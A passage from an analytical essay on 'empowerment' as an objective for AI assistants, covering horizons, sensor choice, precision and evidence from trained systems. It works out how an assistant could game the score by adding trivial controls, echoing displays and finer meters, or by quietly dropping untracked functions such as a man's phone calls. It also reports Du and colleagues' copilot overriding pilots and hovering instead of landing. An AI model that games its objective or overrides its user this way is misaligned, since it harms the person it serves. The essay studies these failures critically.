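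Whether scarcity leads an empowerment maximizer to do harm depends on how much time or money each bit takes. Suppose an assistant can spend 12 hours a week on the man from the previous section. Keeping his trips to the clinic possible takes 4 hours, installing and maintaining a lamp takes 1 hour, and each adds 1 bit. A maximizer would spend all 12 hours on lamps. If the house had sockets for only eight lamps, the assistant would install those first and then have 4 hours left for the clinic. It gives up a useful channel only while the freed time or money could add more bits elsewhere. An assistant that writes software is unlikely to run out of trivial channels, because it can add options to a menu with almost no effort. But because those options take so little effort, they may take nothing away from the clinic. The danger is greatest when trivial channels take a little time or money and useful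 ones take a lot.

Controls themselves can be scarce. Suppose a person has a remote with four buttons and the assistant decides what they do. If each button opens one of the four dead-end rooms, three steps allow 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. If each button works a lamp, three steps allow 5³ = 125 histories, or 6.97 bits. The lamps still score higher if we count only final states, with 15 patterns against 5 places. Both cases have four buttons, so the lamps score higher only because the person can keep using them, whereas entering a room ends their choices. Many important decisions, such as having an operation or selling a house, also can't be undone on the next step.

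The person's attention is also scarce, so trivial options can distract from useful ones. Adding fifty settings to a menu may make it hard to find the one that calls a doctor. Capacity still counts that setting in full because it treats the person as able to find and use every option, so the assistant has no reason to keep the menu short.

### Random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how closely the measures agree in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person has eight possible actions. Each action leads to one of five outcomes, with probabilities drawn at random. Any of the outcomes could be the person's goal, and the person picks the action most likely to achieve it.

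The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, of which the minimum from attainment accounted for 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, although no outcome was worthless. Two unrelated measures choosing among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it with a coin flip. The two measures agreed more closely on the full rankings, averaging 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Empowerment and the minimum from attainment averaged 0.58, the lowest of the three pairings, and this pairing bears most directly on whether people get what they want.

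The measures can disagree even without trivial channels because empowerment assumes the best mix of actions, which may leave out the unreliable ones. A person with a goal has to use whichever action gives them the best chance, even if that chance is poor. In about a third of the states, the same action was also the best choice for two different goals, so an observer couldn't tell those goals apart.

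The state with the most goal revelation usually had high empowerment too, ranking at the 98th percentile on average, which is reassuring about assistants that maximize goal revelation. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would instead choose the state with the most empowerment, and the preprint doesn't report how much worse off that choice would leave the person. Agreement between the two measures also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions. A real home has far more of both, as well as trivial things to control, such as lamps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that adding outcomes that serve no goal could reduce the agreement to zero.

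### Does looking further ahead help?

Three steps is a short horizon. Over a lifetime, money, health and knowledge open up far more futures than lamps do, so an assistant that looked far enough ahead might protect them first. This reply extends an argument by Cannell, who doesn't discuss lamps. He claims that as the planning horizon lengthens, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge, and that empowerment picks out the path they share. A commenter objected that a simulated spacecraft with too much weight on empowerment hovers instead of landing. Cannell answered that hovering maximizes only "myopic empowerment". If fuel were limited and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, landing would give the most empowerment.

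He also cites an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, in which an assistant with a short horizon blocked the agent it was helping from entering a tunnel, because the tunnel offered few options. With a longer horizon, the assistant stepped aside and the agent could collect the reward at the far end. A longer horizon can therefore make an assistant more helpful, but whether it makes useful control outscore trivial control depends on how fast each count grows.

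In the hall with dead-end rooms, a longer horizon widens the switches' lead over the doors. After 30 steps, the doors allow 121 histories, or 6.92 bits, while the switches score 90 bits. But this example is unfair to Cannell, because his argument is about things that lead to further options, and the rooms lead nowhere. Suppose a healthy person with some money chooses at every step between two options with different, lasting results, such as which of two skills to learn. After T steps they could be living any of 2ᵀ different lives, which is T bits whether we count histories or final states.

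| Steps | Seven switches, whole histories (bits) | Seven switches, final states (bits) | One lasting choice per step (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 30 | 7 | 10 |
| 30 | 90 | 7 | 30 |

The reply works if empowerment is measured over final states and the number of switches is fixed. The switches produce no new patterns after seven steps, and the lasting choices overtake them at the eighth. The reply fails if empowerment is measured over whole histories, because the switches add 3 bits at every step and the lasting choices add only 1, so looking further ahead widens the gap. The person would need more than eight lasting options at every step to reverse it.

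The assistant could also undo the success on final states by installing more switches, or a screen that lists every flip, like the one in the previous section that shows the last five moves. The switches would then score 90 bits again. If the screen listed everything the person did, empowerment would reach its maximum, and a rich and varied life could at best tie with the list at any horizon. Another of Cannell's commenters imagined an extreme version, in which a machine forces someone to sit at a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action would matter enormously, but the person would have no idea how to get anything they wanted.

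A long horizon does protect health. If the man in the house would die at step 10 without treatment, he would lose 60 of the 90 bits he could get from the switches in 30 steps. An assistant looking three steps ahead would miss this, while one looking 30 steps ahead would get him to the clinic, even if only to preserve his control of the switches. It would protect his food, warmth and enough money to pay for them for the same reason, but not his calls to his daughter, unless they help to keep him alive or open up other options.

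Cannell himself limits the claim in his responses to Steven Byrnes, which are included in Byrnes's critique, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. He says that the argument requires a long enough gap between when people gain power and when they use it, and that it covers only the long-term part of what they want. Byrnes objects that an assistant built this way would never want people to spend their power on the things they care about. Cannell suggests two ways around this. The assistant could maximize people's empowerment as of a fixed date, such as 2048, and be indifferent to how they use it afterwards. It could also learn what people want in the short term and serve that directly. The second approach would cover a call to a daughter this afternoon, but it would require the assistant to work from the man's goals again, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

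The calculation is also difficult. Seven switches and 30 steps already allow about 10²⁷ histories, and a real house has no simple formula for counting them. Cannell accepts that nobody can compute the true capacity over long horizons and expects practical systems to approximate it. He thinks designers are unlikely to use an approximation bad enough to break his argument. But if the approximation looks only a few steps ahead, the assistant faces the same choice as in the hall with three steps left, where the switches score higher on either count.

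## Can the choice of measured variables be gamed?

The switches in the hall scored 9 bits only because the state included their positions. If Ruiz-Serra and colleagues had recorded only where the person stands, the switches would have scored 0 bits, and the assistant would have unlocked the doors. Every calculation of empowerment requires someone to decide which features of the world count as an effect and how precisely to record them. A designer can choose badly, and an assistant that maximizes the score may also be able to change the world, or the recording, so that a reasonable choice stops working.

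### A box the agent can't see

Klyubin and colleagues used the box on their endless grid to test how much the choice of measured variables matters. They calculated five-step empowerment for an agent that senses only its own position and for one that also senses the box. They did this with a box the agent can push and with a box that never moves.

| The box | Agent senses only its own position (bits) | Agent also senses the box (bits) |
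|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.86 to 5.93 |
| Moves when the agent pushes it | 5.93 everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so an agent close to it can reach as few as 58 cells instead of 61. Sensing the box makes no difference, because its position never changes. If the box can be moved, it doesn't block the agent, so an agent that can't sense it can reach 61 cells from anywhere, as if the grid were empty. If the agent does sense the box, each result is a pair of positions (its own and the box's), and the agent can reach about 220 pairs from the best starting cells. Klyubin and colleagues call the box "an extra reservoir for empowerment".

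Sensing the box doesn't let an agent bring about any new state of the world. As Salge and colleagues point out in their review, an agent without the sensor can push the box to all the same places, and the sensor only tells those states apart. The extra 1.86 bits come entirely from the measurement, but they would still change what a maximizer does. An agent that senses the box would walk towards it, while one that doesn't would have no preference about where to stand. Salge and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect deliberately. For example, a designer who wants a robot to focus on moving around could calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone.

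Measured losses depend on the sensors in the same way. If someone took the box away, the score of the agent that senses it would fall by up to 1.86 bits. The other agent's score would stay at 5.93 bits, although it would have lost the same ability to move the box.

### Letting a search choose the sensors

Salge and colleagues also describe later experiments in which Klyubin's group used a computer search to choose the sensors. The agent moved on an endless grid, where the concentration of a marker substance fell with distance from a central cell. It carried several sensors, each at a fixed distance and direction from its body, and it registered only which sensor detected the most of the substance. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs found so far, changed the number and positions of the sensors to maximize four-step empowerment.

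Every extra sensor allows one more possible reading, and the search could always put a useless sensor where it did no harm, so the score alone would not favor using fewer sensors. To avoid degenerate designs, the researchers applied a small penalty for each sensor, which made adding one worthwhile only if it raised the score by more than the penalty.

The best sensor design depended on where the agent started. When the agent started at the center, the search arranged the sensors around its body. When it started seven or more cells away, the search clustered some of them roughly where the center lay. Further out still, the cluster became a line that registered only the direction of the center, although the search hadn't been programmed to replace a location sensor with a direction sensor.

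Salge and colleagues present this as a success, since the search found sensors that suited each place. The same result is worrying for an assistant, because a search that can choose what to measure will select whatever responds most to the agent's actions, regardless of what the agent needs.

When the group evolved the agent's actuators instead, many different arrangements reached the maximum score. They suggest this is because an agent can choose its actions freely, and so make full use of almost any set of actuators, but has to take information from the environment in whatever form it comes. In these experiments, the score depended much more on the choice of sensors than of actuators.

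### When the sensors record everything

A score is also useless if it is equally high everywhere. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent with a horizon of 100 steps in a maze of 100 cells. The agent can get from any cell to any other in that time, so its empowerment is the same in the worst dead end and at the best crossing, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. Sensors that record every past action have the same effect, because they keep the score at its ceiling in every state.

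Once the score is at this ceiling, real losses no longer lower it. Suppose someone walls the grid agent into a single cell, where it can still try to move but never succeeds. If its sensors report only its position, its five-step empowerment drops from 5.93 bits to 0. If they also report its last five actions, its empowerment stays at 11.61 bits, because the record still distinguishes all 3,125 sequences it can attempt. Similarly, if an assistant includes a log of every key a person presses when it measures their empowerment, the person could lose their car, their job and their friends, and the score would not fall as long as they could still press the keys.

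An assistant with a saturated score has no reason to add more lamps, but also no reason to protect the person's options. Some proposals, such as the one by Du and colleagues, add the person's empowerment to another reward. If empowerment is the same whatever the assistant does, only the other reward affects its choices, and the assistant would give up any of the person's options for the slightest gain in that reward.

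Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who were so powerful and knew so much that they could find meaningful interaction only through humans, whose knowledge and power were limited. They conclude that empowerment needs limits on both sensing and acting, but leave open what those limits should be.

### How precisely should it measure?

The number of distinguishable results also depends on precision. Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and nothing disturbs it. If the measure records the position to one decimal digit, there are ten results, or 3.32 bits. Each further digit adds 3.32 bits, so a perfectly exact dial has infinite capacity.

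The formula for continuous variables gives the same answer. It uses a version of entropy that can be negative, and which is 0 for a dial position spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once someone knows the position exactly, this entropy is minus infinity, so

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A) = 0 − (−∞) = ∞

Real devices always have some noise, but a computer simulation may have none. Salge and colleagues explain that the score can then reach the logarithm of the number of available action sequences. They call this value meaningless and say designers have to add an assumption about noise to get a useful one. The designer's assumption therefore partly determines how empowered the person appears to be.

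Rounding keeps empowerment finite but creates other errors. In an example by Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the measure rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 it can step to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so its empowerment is 0. From 1.5 it can step to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so its empowerment is 1 bit, even though it can move equally freely from both points. With three steps instead of one, empowerment is higher at 1.0. An agent starting there ends between 0.4 and 1.6, so its rounded position can be 0, 1 or 2 (1.58 bits), while an agent starting at 1.5 ends between 0.9 and 2.1, which still rounds to only 1 or 2.

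*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bits gained from precise measurement can be worth almost nothing. The paper considers a person with K actions, each of which leads permanently to a different place. It measures empowerment at a random later moment, by which the person has left the starting point with probability γ, and the score is γ log₂ K. With 1,024 places and a γ of 0.9, that is 9 bits. The score doesn't depend on the distance between the places, so any number of places, and therefore any number of bits, can fit inside an arbitrarily small region of a continuous line. If the value of an outcome changes smoothly from place to place, choosing among nearly identical places gains the person almost nothing. For instance, leaving out the factor γ, a motor that can hang a picture at any of 1,024 heights within one millimeter would add 10 bits, as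 much as ten lamps that can each be on or off.

Like Myers and colleagues, Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound on average reward that rises with empowerment. Their version covers worlds with a finite number of states, where each state has an independent random reward that the person learns before acting. This bound also assumes that any two states may differ in value. If a designer splits each state into two halves and the person can choose between them, empowerment rises by up to 1 bit and the guaranteed reward rises too, but someone who doesn't care which half they get gains nothing. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that when rewards vary more along some distinctions than others, a highly empowered state may not help the person at all.

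Finer measurement inflates the score only if the person can control the extra detail. If chance decides which half of a state the person ends up in, splitting the state adds no empowerment, for the same reason that a random television adds none.

### Four ways for an assistant to raise the score

These results suggest four ways an assistant could raise a person's measured empowerment without giving them more control over anything consequential. The four ways are inferences from the formula rather than experimental findings, since the experiments above all concern agents' own empowerment and none included an assistant.

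Even when the designer chooses the measured variables, an assistant can change the environment so that those variables respond more readily to the person. Suppose the designer tracks everything movable in a man's house, including six window blinds that take him most of an afternoon to wind up by hand. If the assistant fits motors, he can produce any of 64 patterns within a few minutes, which adds nearly 6 bits to his measured empowerment over a short horizon. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, found that agents maximizing their own empowerment made similar changes to the landscape of a simulated block world inspired by the game *Minecraft*. Agents with different bodies produced visibly different landscapes.

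Much of this rebuilding is useful. In one of their experiments, the agent dealt with dangers to its survival and made the world easier to move around in. They also cite a study in which people performing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when empowerment was high. But a wheelchair ramp and a motorized blind both make the tracked world more responsive, and the score doesn't show which one the man needs.

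An assistant can also add displays that echo the person's inputs. Suppose the man answers four yes-or-no questions about when he would like a nurse to visit. The assistant shows him a summary of his answers, but the nurse comes at nine every morning whatever he chose. There are 16 possible summaries, so a measure based on what he sees gives him 4 bits of empowerment, even though he has no influence over the visits. Here the designer chose to count what appears on screens, which the assistant controls.

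In other systems, nobody lists the variables. The assistant learns a compact summary of its camera images, and the score depends on what that summary contains. If training favours summaries with high empowerment, the summary will shift towards details that the person can control reliably. In an earlier example, the choice to take a drug that cures half of all patients gave 0.32 bits of empowerment, while control of a lamp gave 1 bit. If the summary had room for only one yes-or-no feature, the highest-scoring version would record whether the lamp is on and leave out whether the patient is well. The sensor search similarly kept whichever arrangement responded best to the agent's actions.

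The designer chooses what training rewards and whether the summary keeps changing once the assistant is in use. Even if training doesn't reward empowerment, the assistant may influence the data used to learn the summary. For example, if it points its cameras at a control panel all day, the summary will contain a lot about the control panel.

The remaining route is to take away control over variables that nobody tracks. If the designer lists every device in the house but not the man's telephone calls, the assistant can stop putting calls through from his friends without lowering its score. It also needs a reason to block them, which scarcity provides, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the optimizer takes resources away from everything its score leaves out. If each call takes up time that the assistant could spend on the blinds, it will stop putting the calls through.

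These routes can combine. For example, once a learned summary no longer reflects the man's health, the assistant can neglect his health without lowering the score.

The assistant can also exploit the precision of the measurements, even when the designer has fixed the rounding and the list of variables. Suppose the measure records room temperature in whole degrees, and the man can move it by 0.2 degrees within the horizon. At 20.0 degrees his thermostat gives him 0 bits, but at 20.5 it gives him 1, so the assistant has a reason to keep the house at 20.5. The assistant could also install a better meter. In the earlier formula for noisy dials, a dial with a power of 15 and one unit of noise carries 2 bits. If a new meter cuts the noise to a hundredth of a unit, the same dial carries 5.28 bits, even though the man uses it exactly as before.

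Salge and colleagues recommend in their review that designers choose the categories in advance and use the same ones in every situation, so that scores remain comparable. This would stop an assistant from redrawing the categories around whatever the man controls at the moment, but not from fitting motors, adding screens or neglecting the telephone.

### World states or perceptions?

*Prediction and Empowerment* distinguishes three kinds of empowerment. State empowerment is control over the state of the world, and observation empowerment is control over sensor readings. Interface empowerment is control over the conditions that determine what someone can sense or do, such as a clear line of sight or permission to open a file.

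Under these definitions, an agent in the best cell near the pushable box has 7.79 bits of state empowerment whether or not it senses the box. Its observation empowerment is 7.79 bits if it senses the box and 5.93 bits if it doesn't.

*Prediction and Empowerment* proves that observation empowerment can't exceed state empowerment if the sensor settings are fixed and actions affect the sensors only by changing the state. This result doesn't apply to the nurse's form, where the man has 4 bits of control over what he sees and none over the visits. The measured state there includes only the visits, and his answers change the summary he sees without changing the visits. *Prediction and Empowerment* doesn't count effects that bypass the state as control through the world, because writing directly to a sensor provides poor evidence about anything outside it.

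Echoing displays are harder to exclude in a real house, because a screen is part of the world. A measure that covered the complete physical state would count every pixel, and the summary would be worth 4 bits again. Measuring states blocks the echoing display only if the designer leaves displays out of the measured state. That would also leave out some useful control, such as being able to bring up a bus timetable or a photograph of a grandchild.

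Measuring perceptions has a different advantage: it removes detail too fine for the person to notice. The picture with 1,024 heights would add almost nothing, since nobody can see a difference of a thousandth of a millimeter, and devices hidden in the attic would add nothing. But anything the man can see still counts, including the blinds and the summary of his form. Even his own movements can add bits. If the assistant locks him in a room with eight different pictures on the walls, he can choose which one to look at, which gives him 3 bits of control over what he sees.

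A measure of perceptions also leaves out important effects that the person doesn't witness. Suppose the man posts a letter to his daughter and a reply would take a week. Within a one-day horizon, he would perceive the same things whether the assistant delivered the letter or threw it away. A measure of world states can register the loss if the state includes the letter's location.

| Route | Does measuring chosen world states block it? | Does measuring perceptions block it? |
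|---|---|---|
| Making tracked variables responsive | No | Only for changes the person can't notice |
| Displays that echo inputs | Yes, if the chosen states leave out displays | No |
| Learned summaries that favor controllable detail | Yes, if the designer fixes the variables by hand | Only for detail the person can't notice |
| Removing control over untracked variables | Only for variables on the list | Only for losses the person would notice within the horizon |

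A designer could try to close the gap in the last row by measuring every variable. No loss would then go entirely unrecorded, but the measure would also include each speck of dust and every position of every picture, so the assistant would have far more trivial details to offset the losses with. A short list of variables makes this inflation harder but leaves more of the man's life unprotected.

The assistant needs an accurate model of the world to measure states, and to measure perceptions it also needs an accurate model of what the person would notice. It may have learned the second model from data it can influence. Requiring a high score on both measures would block the hidden devices and, if the measured states leave out displays, the nurse's form. The motorized blinds would still pass, because moving them is a real change that the man can see.

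Interface empowerment can capture control that both of the other measures miss. Suppose the man can decide whether the assistant may sign documents for him, and whether he can read its records of his health. These two settings are worth 2 bits of interface empowerment. If the designer tracks only the devices in the house, the assistant can take over both settings without lowering the man's score. Adding interface empowerment to the total would count that loss, but the assistant could offset it by adding two settings for the menu's color.

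*Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, deals with such padding by counting a controllable variable only if changing it would reveal more about a specified target or alter the value of what happens later. The draft compares empowerment with and without this relevance test in a very small environment, which has a hidden 4-bit target and an unrelated 8-bit variable that the agent can set freely. An agent that maximizes ordinary empowerment sets the unrelated variable and never inspects the target, so it later has to guess the target and is right 6.2% of the time, or about 1 in 16. With the relevance test, the agent inspects the target and is right every time.

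The environment was simple enough to calculate exactly, so the failure comes from the objective rather than a poor search. The environment's target was also specified in advance. In a house, somebody would have to decide that the man's health is a target and the color of a menu isn't, which the draft describes as a normative choice. Measures that use goals instead of variables face a similar problem, because a system can game the choice of goals.

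## Has this happened in trained systems?

The failures described so far come from calculations on small invented worlds, such as the hall with seven switches. A trained assistant that made the same choice would be much stronger evidence. Du et al., Myers et al. and Ellis et al. all trained assistants on versions of human empowerment. None of them reports an assistant that raised a person's score by adding trivial channels, although one failure comes close. This is weak reassurance, because their test environments gave the assistants little opportunity to do so. Robots that maximize a similar quantity for themselves, however, have ended up producing trivial effects that nobody deliberately built into their environments.

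### Sixteen ways to bend a knee

Skill discovery is a way to train a robot before it has a task. The robot receives a label, such as a number from 1 to 16, and must behave distinctively enough that an observer could identify the label from the robot's state. Researchers hope it will learn varied behaviors, such as walking in different directions, that they can reuse for later tasks. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that this maximizes the same quantity as goal revelation, except that the hidden variable is the robot's label instead of a person's goal.

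*Diversity Is All You Need* (2019), by Eysenbach and colleagues, gave its name to one such method, DIAYN. It maximizes

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

where Z is the label and S is a state the robot visits. At the start of each attempt the computer draws a label at random, and the robot acts with that label as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, sees the state and guesses the label. The robot earns more when the discriminator gives the true label a higher probability, and the discriminator learns from the same attempts, so the two improve together.

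With 16 equally likely labels, H(Z) is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the score reaches this maximum once the discriminator always identifies the right label. A robot scores 4 bits whether it walks in 16 different directions or stands still and bends a knee to 16 slightly different angles, and bending a knee is much easier to learn.

In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested skill-discovery methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A version of DIAYN with a continuous label and a related method, DADS, discovered only poses unless the researchers added a trick to encourage movement. Park and colleagues trace this to the invariance that lets a lamp count as much as a pill. Rescaling the states doesn't change mutual information, so infinitely many behaviors tie for the best score, and training tends to end at whichever is easiest to learn.

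The tie depends on precision. If the robot's knee shook by several degrees, the discriminator would confuse neighboring angles, and the robot would have to make larger movements to earn all 4 bits. Simulators have very little such shaking.

Researchers were already addressing this by letting the discriminator see only the robot's horizontal position, so that poses weren't rewarded and the robot had to walk. This works, but a person has to know in advance which variables matter, and the robot learns only skills that involve travel. Other methods from 2020 and 2021 added a separate reward for exploring. Park and colleagues found that a pure exploration reward wasn't enough to produce large, consistent movements.

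Their own remedy changes the objective, starting from a version of the mutual information score that uses only the first and last states of an attempt. Let z be the label, written as a direction with a length, and let φ be a learned map from the robot's states to the same kind of quantity. The displacement over one attempt is d = φ(last state) − φ(first state). Apart from a constant, the score is

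−½‖z − d‖² = d·z − ½‖d‖² + constant

The first term on the right grows as the displacement gets longer in the direction of the label, but the second lowers the score. If the label has length 1 and the displacement points the same way, a displacement of length 1 scores 1 − ½ = 0.5, and one of length 2 scores 2 − 2 = 0. The robot therefore gains nothing from a displacement longer than the label. It may not have to go anywhere, because training can produce a map φ that turns a twitch of the knee into a displacement of length 1.

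Park and colleagues drop the second term and forbid the stretching. They require

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

for any two states x and y, a condition that mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. A pose that changes the robot's state by 0.1 can now score at most 0.1, while a walk that changes it by 10 can score up to 10. They report that robots trained this way covered more of the state space than those trained with earlier methods in five simulated environments. The robots also earned the highest final rewards on seven later tasks, which included guiding a simulated humanoid through a series of goals.

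These experiments are the best evidence that training can find trivial distinctions by itself, since nobody gave the Ant robot a switchboard or told it to ignore walking. But the robot was maximizing its own score and gave up nothing that a person needed, so the experiments don't show an assistant trading away someone's useful control.

The remedy also transfers badly to people. If an assistant counted how far a person can move the world, precise but tiny adjustments would stop adding to the score, such as using a motor to hang a picture at any of 1,024 heights. But dragging a sofa across the room would count for far more than swallowing a pill, even if the pill mattered more to the person. Distance, unlike mutual information, also depends on units. If a designer records lamp brightness from 0 to 1,000 and the front door as 0 or 1, the lamps will count for more than the door.

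### An information score for interfaces

The best evidence in favor of such measures comes from people who use awkward controls. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, studied interfaces that turn a raw signal, such as the movement of someone's eyes, into the action of a robot or computer. They wanted a way to rank interfaces without knowing what the users were trying to do. Their score is the mutual information between a person's command and the change that follows it:

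I(X; (S,S′)) = I(S;X) + I(X;S′|S)

X is the command, S is the state before it, and S′ is the state after it. The score uses the commands people actually give, whereas empowerment takes a maximum over possible commands.

Reddy and colleagues applied the score to five datasets from earlier studies, with 12 participants in each and more than 540,000 time steps in total. Participants had typed by looking at one of eight buttons, steered a simulated robot arm with their eyes, or played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. In four of the five datasets, a higher score predicted greater success at the task. The average rank correlation was a moderate 0.43. In every dataset, people did best with the interface that had the highest average score, though some comparisons were between only two interfaces.

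One term of the score, I(X;S′|S), measures the person's influence on the next state. Reddy and colleagues point out that this one-step term is the same for a good keyboard and a shuffled one if people press the same keys, so they add I(S;X), which is high when the situation largely determines what the person presses. They assume that a confusing interface makes people's commands more random.

The added term doesn't entirely solve the problem. In the first term, random pressing raises H(X|S), the uncertainty about the command given the situation, and so lowers the score. In the second term, the same quantity appears with a plus sign. The two cancel, which leaves

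I(X; (S,S′)) = H(X) − H(X|S,S′)

For example, suppose a typist copies letters from a screen. There are four letters, equally common, and four keys.

| Keyboard and typist | I(S;X) (bits) | I(X;S′\|S) (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar layout, typist always presses the right key | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shuffled layout, typist presses keys at random | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Disconnected keyboard, typist presses keys at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
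| Disconnected keyboard, typist keeps copying | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The confused typist in the second row gets the same score as the fluent one in the first. The typist in the last row controls nothing and still gets the full 2 bits, because the presses follow the letters on the screen. People would probably stop copying once they noticed that nothing appeared, so the second row is a more realistic worry.

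Since the scores did predict success, bad interfaces must have lowered them in some other way. Some commands probably had no distinct effect, as when a cursor is stuck at the edge of the screen. The estimation method may also have lowered the scores, because Reddy and colleagues trained the network that estimates them for only 1,000 steps on limited data, and erratic commands are harder to learn from. Both explanations are guesses, but they suggest the correlation may not hold for other interfaces or better estimators.

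One of the Lunar Lander data sets at first gave the opposite result, with lower empowerment scores when people played more successfully. In that study, an assistant kept players from crashing by ignoring a large fraction of their commands. This reduced their influence over the next instant but increased their influence over where the craft ended up, since a crash ends the game. When Reddy and colleagues compared each command with the state up to 1,000 steps later, the score's correlation with success became positive.

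Reddy and colleagues didn't train their assistant on the one-step score. But a designer who used that score to choose between interfaces would have favored one that responds immediately to every key tap over one that helps people land. Because the data came from real players, this result is firmer evidence than the calculated examples that measured influence and useful control can move in opposite directions. It also shows how much the score depends on the horizon. Reddy and colleagues chose the longer horizon after comparing the scores with the players' true rewards, which a designer who doesn't know the task couldn't do. They describe this need to know the right timescale as the main limit on how widely their method applies.

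The researchers also knew the tasks when they chose the variables. The state recorded only which button was pressed in the typing data, and only the craft's horizontal position in both lander data sets. Neither state included anything like a lamp, so we can't infer from the correlations how the score would change in a house full of lamps.

In another experiment, Reddy and colleagues ran a search to maximize the information score while people used the interface. Twelve participants used a mouse to move a cursor to a target, while the interface rotated the mouse's direction by a fixed angle. The search tried up to 30 angles per person. Maximizing the score helped people in this case, since they reached the targets faster with the angles the search found than with random ones. Across users and interfaces, the rank correlation between score and success was 0.87.

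The search usually settled near an angle of 0 or 180 degrees. At 180 degrees the cursor moves the opposite way from the hand, which carries as much information as moving the same way. Participants could cope with this, and one described doing the opposite of the usual movement. They found 90 degrees the hardest. Participants rated their feeling of control at 4.92 out of 7 for the trained interface and 4.08 for the random ones, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with 12 people.

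The search could change only the rotation angle, so it could not add a trivial channel. The largest interface in the paper had eight adjustable numbers. The first author used it to learn to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures, and after 200 attempts could usually avoid crashing and occasionally land.

### Moving blocks and landing spacecraft

Du and colleagues first tested their assistant in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The person heads for a randomly chosen cell, and the assistant can push the blocks aside but isn't told which cell. The assistant estimates the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of person and blocks.

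When the person was trapped in the center, this assistant always freed them, and they reached their goal in 4.80 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates had the same success rate when one of them was right, and the person needed only 2.57 steps on average. The person succeeded only 55% of the time when neither candidate was right, and 50% of the time when every cell was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant had pushed a block onto the goal, and the person waited beside it forever.

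This is a fair demonstration that empowerment can help when an assistant might guess the person's goal wrongly, but trivial control could not have appeared in it. The person couldn't move the blocks, and any cell could be the goal, so every additional cell the person could reach was a possible goal. The experimenters made the goals uniformly distributed, as Myers and colleagues assume in their proof.

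For tests with real people, Du and colleagues moved to Lunar Lander and replaced capacity with a faster proxy that differs from empowerment. From each state, a program simulates ten random trajectories and calculates the variance of the lander's final positions. A large variance means the craft could end up in widely separated places.

| What can happen next | Variance of final positions | Empowerment (bits) |
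|---|---|---|
| The pilot chooses between −1 m and +1 m | 1 m² | 1 |
| The pilot chooses between −10 m and +10 m | 100 m² | 1 |
| A gust picks −10 m or +10 m, whatever the pilot does | 100 m² | 0 |
| The pilot chooses among 1,024 evenly spaced points within 1 mm | Less than one ten-millionth of a m² | 10 |

Like the distance rule for robots, the proxy gives almost no credit for tiny distinctions. But it also counts the gust, which true empowerment would leave out, so the random television described earlier would raise the score. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes the noise is small and the same everywhere.

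The copilot was rewarded for successful landings at the goal and, with a weight of 0.001, for the proxy. It couldn't observe the goal, but it kept a record of the pilot's last 20 inputs. In a study with 20 people, pilots landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained on landings alone. In simulations, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that chose the wrong action 30% of the time, but a pilot with slow reactions did about equally well with either copilot.

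Participants said the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters. Most could use the extra stability to reach the goal. They also rated their control over the lander higher with the copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

At higher weights on the bonus, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, and in the worst cases it prevented landing altogether. Hovering keeps the proxy high because a steady craft in mid-air can reach many positions, while one on the ground can reach very few. Du and colleagues define the bonus so that it depends only on the state of the craft, not on whether the copilot obeys the pilot, so it can credit the pilot with movements that the copilot no longer allows.

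This is the closest any of these assistants came to inflating measured empowerment. The copilot kept final positions in mid-air available instead of allowing the landing the pilot wanted, though those positions serve none of the pilot's goals. But it didn't build or add anything trivial, and the problem was partly that the proxy doesn't account for who is steering. When the proxy had a low weight, the reward for landing kept it useful.

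### Influence in a simulated kitchen

Myers and colleagues avoid the second problem by measuring influence under the person's and the assistant's actual behavior. They train one network to estimate how likely future states are given the person's action, and another to estimate the same thing without the action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates. If a step to the left makes a future state four times as likely, that state adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits to the reward.

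A channel that the person never uses adds nothing to effective empowerment. In the hall with seven switches, effective empowerment is 0 bits with the switches on and 2 bits with the doors unlocked, so an assistant that maximizes it would unlock the doors.

But the score also leaves out useful options that the person isn't using. If the assistant locked in the woman who spends her day in an armchair, her score wouldn't fall. An assistant could also raise the score by getting people to use trivial controls. If it asks a man every morning to choose one of 16 colors for the kitchen lights, he gains up to 4 bits of influence over the lights, depending on how much his choices vary.

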